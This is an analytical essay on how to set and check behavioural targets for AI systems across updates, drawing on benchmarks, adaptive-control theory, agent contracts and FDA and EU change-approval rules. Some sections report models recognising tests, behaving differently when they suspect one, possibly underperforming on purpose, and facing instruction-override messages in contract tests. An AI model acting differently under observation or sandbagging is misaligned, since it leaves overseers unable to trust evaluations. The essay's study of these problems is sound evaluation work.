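A system may behave differently because it can do something it couldn't do before. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared repeated runs of several systems on the original test. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that none of the others did. It was also the only one that could search the web, which Epoch AI considers the likely explanation.

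For a propensity, a new tool can make a perfect record meaningless. An assistant that can't issue refunds never issues an improper one. If the company gives version 3 a refund tool and five improper refunds follow in the first month, the assistant's judgement may be no worse than before. It simply had no opportunity to go wrong. The chance of a violation at any step is the product of two factors:

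P(opportunity) × P(violation given an opportunity).

Suppose version 2 could reach account data in one step out of 100 and disclosed it improperly in 1% of those cases. Its rate of improper disclosure was then 0.01% per step. If wider access lets the assistant reach account data in one step out of ten, the rate rises to 0.1%, even though the assistant still discloses the data improperly in only 1% of the cases where it can reach it.

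A test can also become a poor measure of the job as capability grows. FrontierMath questions have answers that a program can check, whereas much of a mathematician's work consists of proofs. Astra's scores of 97.6% and 3% show that one may be a poor guide to the other, although the second test is also far harder. Adamczewski and Bloom list several famous open problems that AI has resolved, so the 3% doesn't mean that AI can't solve such problems. However, the failure rate, budget and amount of human help behind those results are undisclosed.

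The support company's test used single-message requests, which suited version 1. Version 4 might instead encounter an improper request at step 600 of a task, in an email it opens while sorting out a bill. The old test would still measure how the assistant handles single-message requests, but these would now be a small part of its job. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, which behaved well in chat but badly as an agent, could have passed this test.

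### Tests that models recognise

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic. Model size may explain part of Anthropic's rise, since its lowest score came from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and its highest from the much larger Opus 4.6.

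A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge. If it does, it might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. On a capability test, it might deliberately underperform or exploit the fact that the task is artificial. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

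*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compared hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test with tasks in which it didn't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the former and 39% of the latter. If these rates held and the model suspected a test in a share s of cases, its measured rate of unsafe actions would be

24s + 39(1 − s) per cent.

The measured rate of dangerous behaviour is 37.5% if the model suspects a test in 10% of runs, and 31.5% if it suspects one in half of them. An update that only made the model more suspicious would therefore appear to make it safer, even though its rate in unsuspecting real use stayed at 39%. This assumes that suspicion causes the difference, but a blatantly dangerous task could both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.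 In one case, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and took the dangerous action anyway, guessing that it was expected to.

Other findings are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that models that mention a test often behave more safely, and that knowledge of evaluations gained in training may make a model safer even when it doesn't mention a test. But when researchers strengthened or weakened test awareness inside models, the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as usual. In his own data, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the rest.

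*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. A plan that set a target for that assessment would have had no figure to compare with the target.

### Per step or per task?

More capable systems take on longer tasks, and this can break a target even when the test, the tools and the tendency all stay the same. Say the assistant has a 0.01% chance of violating a data rule at each step, such as opening a record or sending a message. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a task of k steps is

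1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k.

If an assistant has a 0.01% chance of failing at each step, independently of the others, its chance of failing at least once is about 0.5% in a task of 50 steps and about 18% in one of 2,000. The rise in failures per task would suggest a serious decline, even though the assistant hadn't changed. If the company had set a limit of 0.5% per task when tasks were short, the assistant would now have to cut its failure rate per step from 0.01% to 0.00025% to meet it.

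The result depends heavily on whether steps are independent. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that a model answers at least one of k wordings of a question correctly. It applies the formula to each question separately and then averages the results, because questions differ. Tasks also differ. If 99 out of 100 tasks carry no risk and the other has a 1% chance of a violation per step, the average is still 0.01% per step, but only about 1% of 2,000-step tasks would contain a violation, not 18%. The company therefore can't work out the rate per task from an average rate per step, and has to watch the assistant do long tasks.

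The right unit depends on how violations cause harm. If each violation exposes one more customer's record, the number of violations matters, and the two cases described above are equal, at an average of 0.2 violations per long task. If a single leak ruins the task or obliges the company to notify a regulator, the share of tasks with at least one leak matters more, and 18% is far worse than 1%.

The total number of steps also matters. With independent steps, ten million steps a year could make up 200,000 short tasks, about 1,000 of which would contain a violation, or 5,000 long tasks, about 900 of which would. The rate per task is 36 times as high for long tasks, yet slightly fewer tasks contain a violation. If version 4 is so useful that the company gives it ten times as many steps, violations rise tenfold while the rate per step stays the same.

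The company therefore needs to track both the rate per opportunity, which shows whether the assistant has changed, and the number of affected customers per year, which shows whether the result is acceptable. The number of affected customers can justify a stricter target even when the assistant is behaving as planned, because a leak harms a customer however many steps went well before it.

Checking a per-task limit also takes more steps as tasks get longer. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of tasks contain a violation, the company needs to run about 600 test tasks and find no violations. That takes 30,000 steps if the tasks are short and 1.2 million if they are long.

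### Which targets last longest?

Some forms of target cope with these changes better than others. The table runs roughly from the most durable to the least.

| Target | Example | Survives | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never give account data to an unverified caller | Longer tasks, new tools, harder tests | The assistant causes the same harm in a way the rule doesn't cover |
| Rate per opportunity | Give out data improperly in under 1% of the cases where it could | Longer tasks, more frequent access | Opportunities are of a new kind or hard to count |
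| Rank | Leak less than four named rivals | Many corrections to the test | The rivals change |
| Absolute score | Refuse 98% of the requests in the test | Very little, unless the test and conditions stay fixed | The test saturates, or the developer trains on similar requests |

A prohibition keeps its meaning as capability grows because it doesn't depend on an average or a particular set of questions. It is also the hardest kind of target to verify, since 600 tasks without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of one in 200.

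To calculate a rate per opportunity, someone has to count the opportunities. Counting is easy when the assistant either opens an account or doesn't, but harder when a more capable assistant could piece together a customer's address from delivery notes that nobody had classed as account data.

Model rankings often stay similar when changes to a test shift the absolute scores. Digital Applied (2026) reports that when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models but their order stayed similar. Sühr and colleagues cite the same pattern for two image-recognition tests that researchers rebuilt. They add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which successive commercial versions usually aren't. Rankings also omit what matters most for safety, which is how often a model fails. The assistant that leaks the least data of five still leaks data if all five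 do. A company that needs to know how much its assistant leaks may therefore prefer an absolute score on a fixed test, despite the flaws of such scores.

### Are neighbouring versions close enough?

A company may not need a target to mean exactly the same thing for every version. Versions 2 and 3 will usually share most of their training, tools and tasks, so comparing them could be useful even if neither can be compared with version 10.

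The 2.44-point drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in knowing when not to give advice supports this. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same replies with an enlarged set of criteria, the drop was 2.53, though this was a fairly weak test because the definition of this behaviour hadn't changed. In a harder test, they had different models play the distressed user, and the drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22. GPT-5 always scored lower than GPT-4.1, although the size of the drop varied by about a point.

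The comparison showed less clearly what had been lost. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5 would have missed a target for default behaviour but met one for what it can do on request.

Even closely related models can be hard to rank. Faghih and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions in several wordings. Averaged over all wordings, the two models scored within 0.1 points of each other. But the older model was 10.0 points ahead on the share of questions it would get right in five wordings out of five, and 9.3 points behind on the share it would get right in at least one. The newer model is better for a student who can ask again, but the older model's pattern would suit an assistant that must refuse every version of an improper request. This pair was the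 most extreme, but the two measures ranked the models differently in 53% of the 118 pairs with nearly equal averages.

Comparisons between neighbouring versions therefore work best for large changes, on a test where scores can still move in both directions, when the tools, task length and unit are the same for both versions. They work less well when added together over many updates, because small errors in the same direction accumulate. Test recognition is a likely source of such errors, since it has tended to rise with each generation. If suspicion of a test grew by 10 percentage points with every update, and had the largest effect on behaviour consistent with the DeepSeek figures, each comparison would make the newer version look 1.5 points better than it was. That error is small compared with a fall of 10 points, but after five updates it would total 7.5 points, more than double the 3-point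 rise, from 95% to 98%, that the support company had planned.

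## What can be fixed in advance instead of a path?

The support company can't forecast its assistant's refusal rates to within a point or two, but it can make commitments that depend less on forecasts. It could allow a range around each planned figure, set conditions that every version must meet, or decide beforehand how it will respond when a version misses its target.

| Commitment | Example | What the company must forecast | What it must measure |
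|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path | 97% refusals in version 2, 98% in version 3 | The score of every version | Scores, more precisely than a practical test allows |
| Range around a path | 95% to 99% in version 2 | Roughly where each version will land | Whether the score is inside the range, allowing for noise |
| Conditions on every version | Refuse at least 95% of improper requests and turn away at most 3% of entitled customers | Only that future versions can meet both | Every condition after every update, including rare failures |
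| Response rule | Restore the previous version within a day if the score falls below 95% | Only that the response will work | Deviations, soon enough to act on them |

No test can confirm an exact path. An assistant with a true refusal rate of 97% would refuse exactly 970 out of 1,000 improper requests in only about 7% of tests. Anyone who enforces an exact path has to tolerate some deviation, so in practice the path becomes a range.

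A range allows for noise, but it still has to be set correctly for each version. If each version has a 90% chance of landing inside its range, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row will do so is 59%. Conditions avoid this problem because they stay the same for every version, but they are hard to check when they concern rare events such as leaks.

How well a response rule works depends heavily on its trigger. If the company restores the old version whenever a new one scores below 96%, it will reject a version with a true rate of 97% about 3% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 95% nearly eliminates these false alarms, but a version whose true rate has fallen to 94% would then pass about one time in ten.

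### How engineers hold a response fixed

Engineers sometimes make a changing system follow a path fixed in advance, even when they don't fully know how the system works. One method, model reference adaptive control, grew out of work on autopilots in the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that a controller with constant settings might work in only a few of them (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*).

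The designer first writes a reference model, a set of equations for how the system should respond to commands. While the real system runs, the controller compares the system's state with the reference model's and adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference. The desired response stays the same throughout.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, simulate a simple system that could represent a robot's joint. With the controller attached, the joint obeys

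y″ + (2ζω − k₁)y′ + (ω² − k₂)y = k₃r,

where y is the joint's angle, y′ its speed, y″ its acceleration and r the commanded angle. The friction ζ and the natural frequency ω belong to the joint, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the controller's settings.

The reference model has ζ = 1 and ω = 10, so the coefficient of y′ should be 2ζω = 20. The real joint has ω = 1 and starts with heavy friction, ζ = 10, so its own coefficient is already 20 and k₁ can be 0. At time 50, ζ drops to 0.1 and the joint's coefficient to 0.2, so k₁ must become −19.8. The controller receives no signal that the friction has changed, but it responds to the growing error and quickly finds new settings, and the joint keeps following the commands. Such a controller doesn't always reach the ideal settings, but it can still remove the error.

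This works only if suitable settings exist, a requirement that engineers call the matching condition. In general form, the system is

x′ = Ax + bu,

where x is its state, A describes how it behaves by itself, u is the control input and b describes where that input acts. The controller sets u = Kx + Lr. If the reference model has the matrices A_m and b_m in place of A and b, the two behave alike when

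A + bK = A_m and bL = b_m.

*Bridging Model Reference Adaptive Control and Data Informativity* (2025) defines the control problem as solvable only when some K and L satisfy equations of this kind. With that K and L, the error shrinks to zero whatever its starting value, if the reference model is stable.

Suppose a flat's only heater is in the kitchen, and the bedroom gets its warmth only through the wall they share. The controller can hold the kitchen at 18 degrees or at 22, but it can't hold the kitchen at 18 and the bedroom at 22.

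Real systems often violate the matching condition, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov. Some newer methods relax it. The main theorem in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) relies on a different assumption, which can hold in many cases where exact matching fails.

### What would matching mean for a language model?

For the support company, the unknown system is the language model, and the controller is whatever the company can adjust around it, such as instructions, filters and thresholds. Each time the company buys a new model, it could readjust these until the assistant behaves as planned.

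Matching the refusal rate alone is easy, since an assistant can refuse everybody, but matching two rates at once is harder. Suppose the strictest instructions make the assistant refuse 98% of improper requests but also turn away 12% of entitled customers, while gentler ones make it refuse 94% and turn away 3%. If stricter wording always raises both rates, no wording will achieve 98% and 3%. The instructions are like the single heater. A tool that checks the caller's identity would be like a second heater, because it can raise one rate without raising the other.

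The model's developer can also retrain the weights, which can produce many more behaviours but has less predictable effects. Adaptive control usually requires the designer to know which way an adjustment will push the system, but retraining can push a model in an unexpected direction. In Kaplan's experiments, for example, training Llama on correct medical advice made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

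Researchers have started to measure which behaviours people can steer a model towards. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines a model's reachable set as the outputs that some added prompt text can make it produce. It reports that as few as four added tokens could make some of the least likely next words the most likely. Reliable control is much harder. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimated what people can reach through dialogue and found control "surprisingly fragile" and heavily dependent on the setting. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes one such test, in which the task was to steer the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small open model. After five turns of feedback, the levels reachable from at least 90% of starting contexts covered barely half the range.

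These findings are compatible. A prompt that produces one strange output in one conversation is mostly useful to an attacker. A behavioural plan needs a single configuration that produces the right behaviour on several measures at once, across thousands of conversations. The formality test is still easier than that because it covers only one measure.

The company could run a rough version of this check before committing to a target. It would try many combinations of instructions and thresholds on the current model, plot the two refusal rates for each, and see whether any combination reaches 98% and 3%. It would have to repeat the check for each new model.

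Timing also differs, because the simulated joint's controller gets a new reading every hundredth of a time unit, whereas a company may get only one useful test result per release. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule, an early method for adjusting controllers from 1958, could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement of the error. A company that reacts to old complaints could overcorrect in a similar way, as OpenAI perhaps did with ChatGPT's warmth in 2025. Vernade and colleagues list dead zones among the later improvements to adaptive control. A dead zone is a range of small errors within which the controller stops adjusting, so that it doesn't react to noise. A permitted range can likewise keep a company from reacting to noise.

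### Contracts for AI agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines conditions with a response rule. It adapts an established software engineering practice in which programmers state what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. Bhardwaj works for the consulting firm Accenture and has a patent pending, so he has a commercial interest in the results.

A contract has four parts. Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. For example, the system must have recorded whether the caller passed the identity check. Invariants, such as never showing personal data, must hold throughout the session. Governance rules limit individual actions, for example by capping the size of a refund. Recovery measures are the steps taken after a violation, such as prompting the model again with the broken rule and asking for a better answer.

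Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. An agent must never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within k steps. The contract also sets the lowest acceptable probability p of meeting these requirements and the share δ of soft rules that the agent may break without triggering the k-step deadline.

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 independent steps, its chance of never slipping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery succeeds after 95% of slips, the chance that the agent recovers from every slip is at least

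1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

The two percentages measure different things, since the agent still makes mistakes just as often. Recovery is good enough for a rude sentence, which the agent can rephrase, but the agent can't undo disclosing a customer's address.

### The drift bound

Bhardwaj gives each agent a drift score D between 0 and 1, based on the rules it breaks and on how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference mix. In his model, drift grows at a natural rate a, while recovery pulls it back at a rate g times its current size:

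change in D per unit of time = a − gD + noise.

The two forces balance at

D* = a/g.

With a = 0.02 and g = 0.10, D* is 0.2. At that point drift adds 0.02 per unit of time and recovery removes 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02.

D* is the long-run average of the score D, so the score can exceed it, although Bhardwaj calls it a bound. In this model, D eventually follows a bell curve centred on D* with a standard deviation of σ/√(2g), where σ is the strength of the noise. If σ is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.067, and the score is above 0.2 half the time and above 0.3 about 7% of the time. A company that needs a ceiling therefore has to set its target average well below that ceiling.

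An update can change both rates. Suppose version 3 of the assistant drifts more slowly by itself, with a at 0.015, but responds half as well to correction, with g down to 0.05. D* then rises to 0.3, and customers get a less reliable assistant even though the model drifts more slowly. After each update the company would have to estimate a and g again from new sessions. It might also need a new reference mix of actions, and Bhardwaj offers no method for deciding when the old one is out of date.

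His results for different models suggest that g can vary widely, though he didn't test any model before and after an update. In 12-turn sessions, corrective prompts always worked on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they worked 50% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B and 17% on Mistral Large 3.

### Do the contracts work?

Bhardwaj's benchmark tests the software that enforces contracts, without a live AI model. It has 200 scenarios, each a scripted record of an agent's actions over five to eight steps with the violations already marked. Half cover ordinary work in five fields, such as customer support and healthcare. Another 50 put the agent under pressure, for example with messages that try to override its instructions, and the last 50 follow a loan application through a chain of three agents. The software found every marked violation. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this shows only that it applies its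 own rules consistently. The scripts already include labels for whether a message contains personal data, and detecting that is often the hard part in practice.

He also ran 1,980 sessions with live models, all on financial advice. The main experiment used seven models and 420 sessions of six turns. In half the sessions, the model saw the contract's rules and had one chance per turn to correct a soft violation. In the other half, it saw no rules. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged all the replies.

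Average compliance with the hard rules was 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without. Only Mistral Large 3 (83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (91.4% to 94.6%) improved significantly. Most of the other models already complied almost perfectly.

The experiment gives no evidence that contracts improve compliance with soft rules. The judge found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, depending on the model, and at most 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj argues that contracts expose violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the figure of 0.3 comes from running the sessions without a contract through the same evaluator afterwards. If the evaluator treated both groups alike, the agents with contracts broke more soft rules, and if it didn't, the gap reflects a difference in checking.

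The evidence for the drift formula is also weak. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by turn 12. The formula implies the opposite shape, with drift rising fastest at the start and then levelling off. Bhardwaj considers the result consistent with drift that settles at D*, but the score was still climbing when the session ended. Switching off recovery should lower g and so increase drift. When Bhardwaj did this in six-turn sessions, the average drift of all four models he tested stayed the same to three decimal places. Agents without a contract have no drift score, so the experiments can't show that contracts reduce drift.

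Contracts can also interfere with other safeguards. Words such as "prohibited" in the contract's instructions triggered a content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, and the filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj chose a less strict one. An update to the filter could therefore change how a contract performs even if the model stays the same.

### Systems that are easier to bound

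Developers could also design learning systems so that their behaviour stays within known limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but report no tests of them.

One is a contractive update rule, which would limit how far apart copies of the assistant can drift. Suppose two copies of the support assistant have different refusal rates. Each session keeps 80% of the difference and adds at most 1 percentage point of new difference. In the long run, the gap can't exceed

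1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points.

The company could promise this limit without forecasting any conversations. But the same shrinkage would erase useful learning, because only about half of what made a copy distinctive would remain after three sessions. A contractive rule also only makes the copies alike, so they could all end up equally careless.

Another option is gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. If forecasts were reliable for five sessions, the company could clear the assistant's memory after the fifth. Customers would then have to explain their problems again. As a compromise, the assistant could keep plain facts, such as a customer's preferred language, and delete its notes on past decisions, which are more likely to lead it to make exceptions.

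Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose circuit-breakers, which pause learning or restore an earlier state when a monitor can no longer predict the system well. They could also help if a system begins to settle into a state that evaluators never explored. Unlike contraction and memory limits, restoring an earlier state also works for a new release.

Rollback restores the system but doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. It also requires a working copy of the old version, which the company may not have if the provider changes the software behind a fixed model name, as apparently happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Restoring the old version also brings back its faults, including any security hole that the update had closed.

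### How wide should the limits be?

A wide range can permit harmful changes, while a narrow one can block improvements. Suppose the company accepts any refusal rate from 93% to 99% for improper requests. A fall from 97% to 93% would stay within the range but more than double the number of improper requests the assistant answers, from 300 to 700 in every 10,000. A range of 96% to 98% would catch that fall, but it would also reject a version that refused 99.5% of improper requests and turned away fewer honest customers.

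The company can avoid part of this problem by limiting each kind of mistake separately. The upper limit on refusals is there only to protect honest customers, so the company could drop it and limit wrongful refusals directly. A version that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds would then pass.

Some updates will still improve one rate and worsen the other. Say the company receives 1,000 improper and 20,000 proper requests a month. Version A refuses 97% of the improper requests and 3% of the proper ones, which results in 30 leaks and 600 wrongful refusals. Version B refuses 99% and 4% respectively, which results in 10 leaks and 800 wrongful refusals. If a leak is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total harm, measured in wrongful refusals, is 2,100 for A and 1,300 for B, so B is better. If a leak is only five times as bad, the totals are 750 and 850, and A is better.

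In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose fixing a budget for risk, which they define as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Their system estimates the risk from how the AI behaves and changes the use of data, hardware or models to keep the total within budget. The AI's behaviour can change as long as the expected harm stays within the budget. But the system can't observe the risk directly, someone has to decide how bad each outcome is, and the mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold in a real deployment. Since the budget applies to the total, the model could also exceed its own share if the data and hardware stayed below theirs.

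The point from which a range is measured matters as well as its width. If the company allows each version's refusal rate to fall up to one percentage point below the previous version's, five updates could take the rate from 97% to 92% without breaking the rule. Measuring every version against a fixed reference would prevent this.

A developer that sets its own limits has a reason to make them loose. Bhardwaj concedes that an agent will score well on a contract with few rules, however badly it behaves in ways the rules don't cover. Someone other than the developer may therefore need to approve the limits before testing starts, as some regulators do when they clear planned changes to a product in advance.

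## How do regulators approve a system that will change?

Regulators usually approve one version of a product, and the maker has to apply again before changing it in a way that affects safety. This works poorly for AI systems, because makers update them often and might put off useful changes to avoid the paperwork. US and EU rules therefore let makers of some systems describe certain changes in advance, so that a regulator or assessor can judge them together with the first version.

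### Approving changes before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that interprets scans or monitors patients. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the version issued in August 2025 keeps them. Manufacturers don't have to have a plan, but if they do, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell.

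The plan begins with a description of the modifications, in which the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same one. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new scanners, and improving results for a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The device must keep its intended use.

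In a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA's MiRa Jacobs said that this part defines what the manufacturer intends the device "to become over time". That sounds like an expected trajectory, and the FDA comes close to one in an example where a manufacturer plans to raise the share of misplaced feeding tubes that its software detects from one stated figure to another. But the plan describes a single step and gives no scores for the versions in between.

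The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers four things:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data away from the training process
- how it will retrain the model
- how it will test the result, including the pass marks and the statistical methods
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing it with the original prevents the slow decline described earlier, which a comparison with only the previous version would miss.

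The last part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

### From retraining to release

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan permits this if the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm, is no more than a fixed amount below the original device's. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin.

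The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on recordings of 1,000 emergencies. The new version misses 20 that the original caught and catches 15 that the original missed, so its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. The standard error is √35/1,000, or about 0.59 points. With 95% confidence, the true loss is less than

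0.5 + 1.645 × 0.59 ≈ 1.5 points.

This is inside the margin, so the update passes on sensitivity. With only 200 emergencies and the same proportions, the loss could be as large as 2.7 points, so the update would fail. An update therefore can't pass just because the test was too small to show harm.

If the false alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA again. It revises the labelling, tells users about the new performance and records the change in its own files.

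If the update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This exception needs policing because each retest gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per test, and the manufacturer finds excuses to test the update three times on fresh data, it has about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

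An update can also fall outside the plan by turning out better than expected. In another version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before but can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new application, because the plan didn't mention prediction or specify how to test it.

A manufacturer also needs a new application if it makes a listed change without following the planned procedure. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that retrains software for recommending ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the software's answers against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

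### What do approved plans cover?

It is unclear how many devices have a plan. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes, but gives no total. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes the plan for SleepStageML, Beacon's software for identifying stages of sleep. To improve accuracy, Beacon may change how the software prepares the signal, the machine learning model, the processing of the model's output and the check on signal quality. Public records for some other devices are less detailed. One person quoted in the article doubts that many manufacturers will use such plans and compares them to an earlier FDA programme that attracted less interest than expected.

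The SleepStageML plan lets Beacon change nearly every part of the algorithm, but the software's purpose stays the same. The public summary alone doesn't show how strict the pass marks are, although their strictness determines how much protection the plan offers.

### The EU's test for a new system

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. The Act treats a system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires another assessment.

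Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea to EU product safety law. Under the general guidance on that law, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

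No provider has yet had to apply the test, because the high-risk rules are not in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

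It is still unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system every year on recent applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups of people. It might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether any of these changes counts depends partly on what the first assessment covered.

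As Schnurr points out, providers can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one costs more but leaves more room for updates. It could leave too much room if a provider describes the changes it foresees as little more than "improvements to the model". The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes guards against this. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr wants them to include worked examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

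### Learning through memory or weights

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, had it assessed and included it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and does not mention weights. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret a related phrase in the Act, "adaptiveness after deployment", as covering stored memories and learning within a conversation. The exception could therefore plausibly apply to a system that learns only through its memory, although official guidance has not yet confirmed this.

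The support assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk unless it helped with decisions such as granting credit or insurance, but a recruiting agent would. Suppose such an agent ranks applicants and keeps notes on whom managers hired. In the first assessment, its provider declared that these notes would affect later rankings, and that the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted would stay below 3 percentage points on a standard set of applications.

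After a year, the gap at one customer is 2 points. The provider planned for this kind of change and the gap is within the declared limit, so the agent needs no new assessment. A gap of 6 points would exceed what the provider assessed, and if the bias also affects compliance with the Act, the change would be a substantial modification. The gap might be 2 points at one customer and 6 at another, because each copy of the agent has its own notes.

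If the customer reconfigures the agent to choose existing staff for promotion, its purpose changes too. That would probably be a substantial modification regardless of the size of the gap, and the customer could legally become the provider and take on a provider's duties.

Suppose the agent keeps no notes and instead adjusts its weights after each hiring decision. The legal test and the answers at 2 and 6 points are the same, but the evidence is harder to obtain. A provider can read an agent's notes, delete a suspicious one and run the ranking again, but it usually can't tell which weight adjustment caused the gap. It can still keep dated copies of the agent and test them all on the same applications. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, a provider whose agent learns through its weights would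 need those dated copies, or something like them, before it could sell the agent.

Gradual learning also makes it hard to say when a modification happened. The gap might grow by a tenth of a point each week, with no single change large enough to matter. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' work. The FDA's comparison with the original device already serves this purpose for planned changes.

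Neither approach deals fully with systems that depend on one another. In one of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses software that estimates a patient's surgical risk beforehand. A second vendor's system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first vendor updates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether their software's output affects other devices, but a vendor may not know what each hospital has connected to its software.

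### What the EU code asks after an update

General-purpose models come under separate rules. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, as published in July 2025, calls for a report from developers on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. The developer must revise the report when it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a serious incident.

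If a developer's own change makes a new risk assessment necessary, the developer must finish the assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. This regular report could cover a series of small updates that didn't individually seem to need a new report.

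The developer doesn't have to list future updates, and at least initially, it decides for itself whether an update has undermined its case. An update that makes a chatbot colder or more talkative could go ahead without a new report, because the code focuses on severe risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control.

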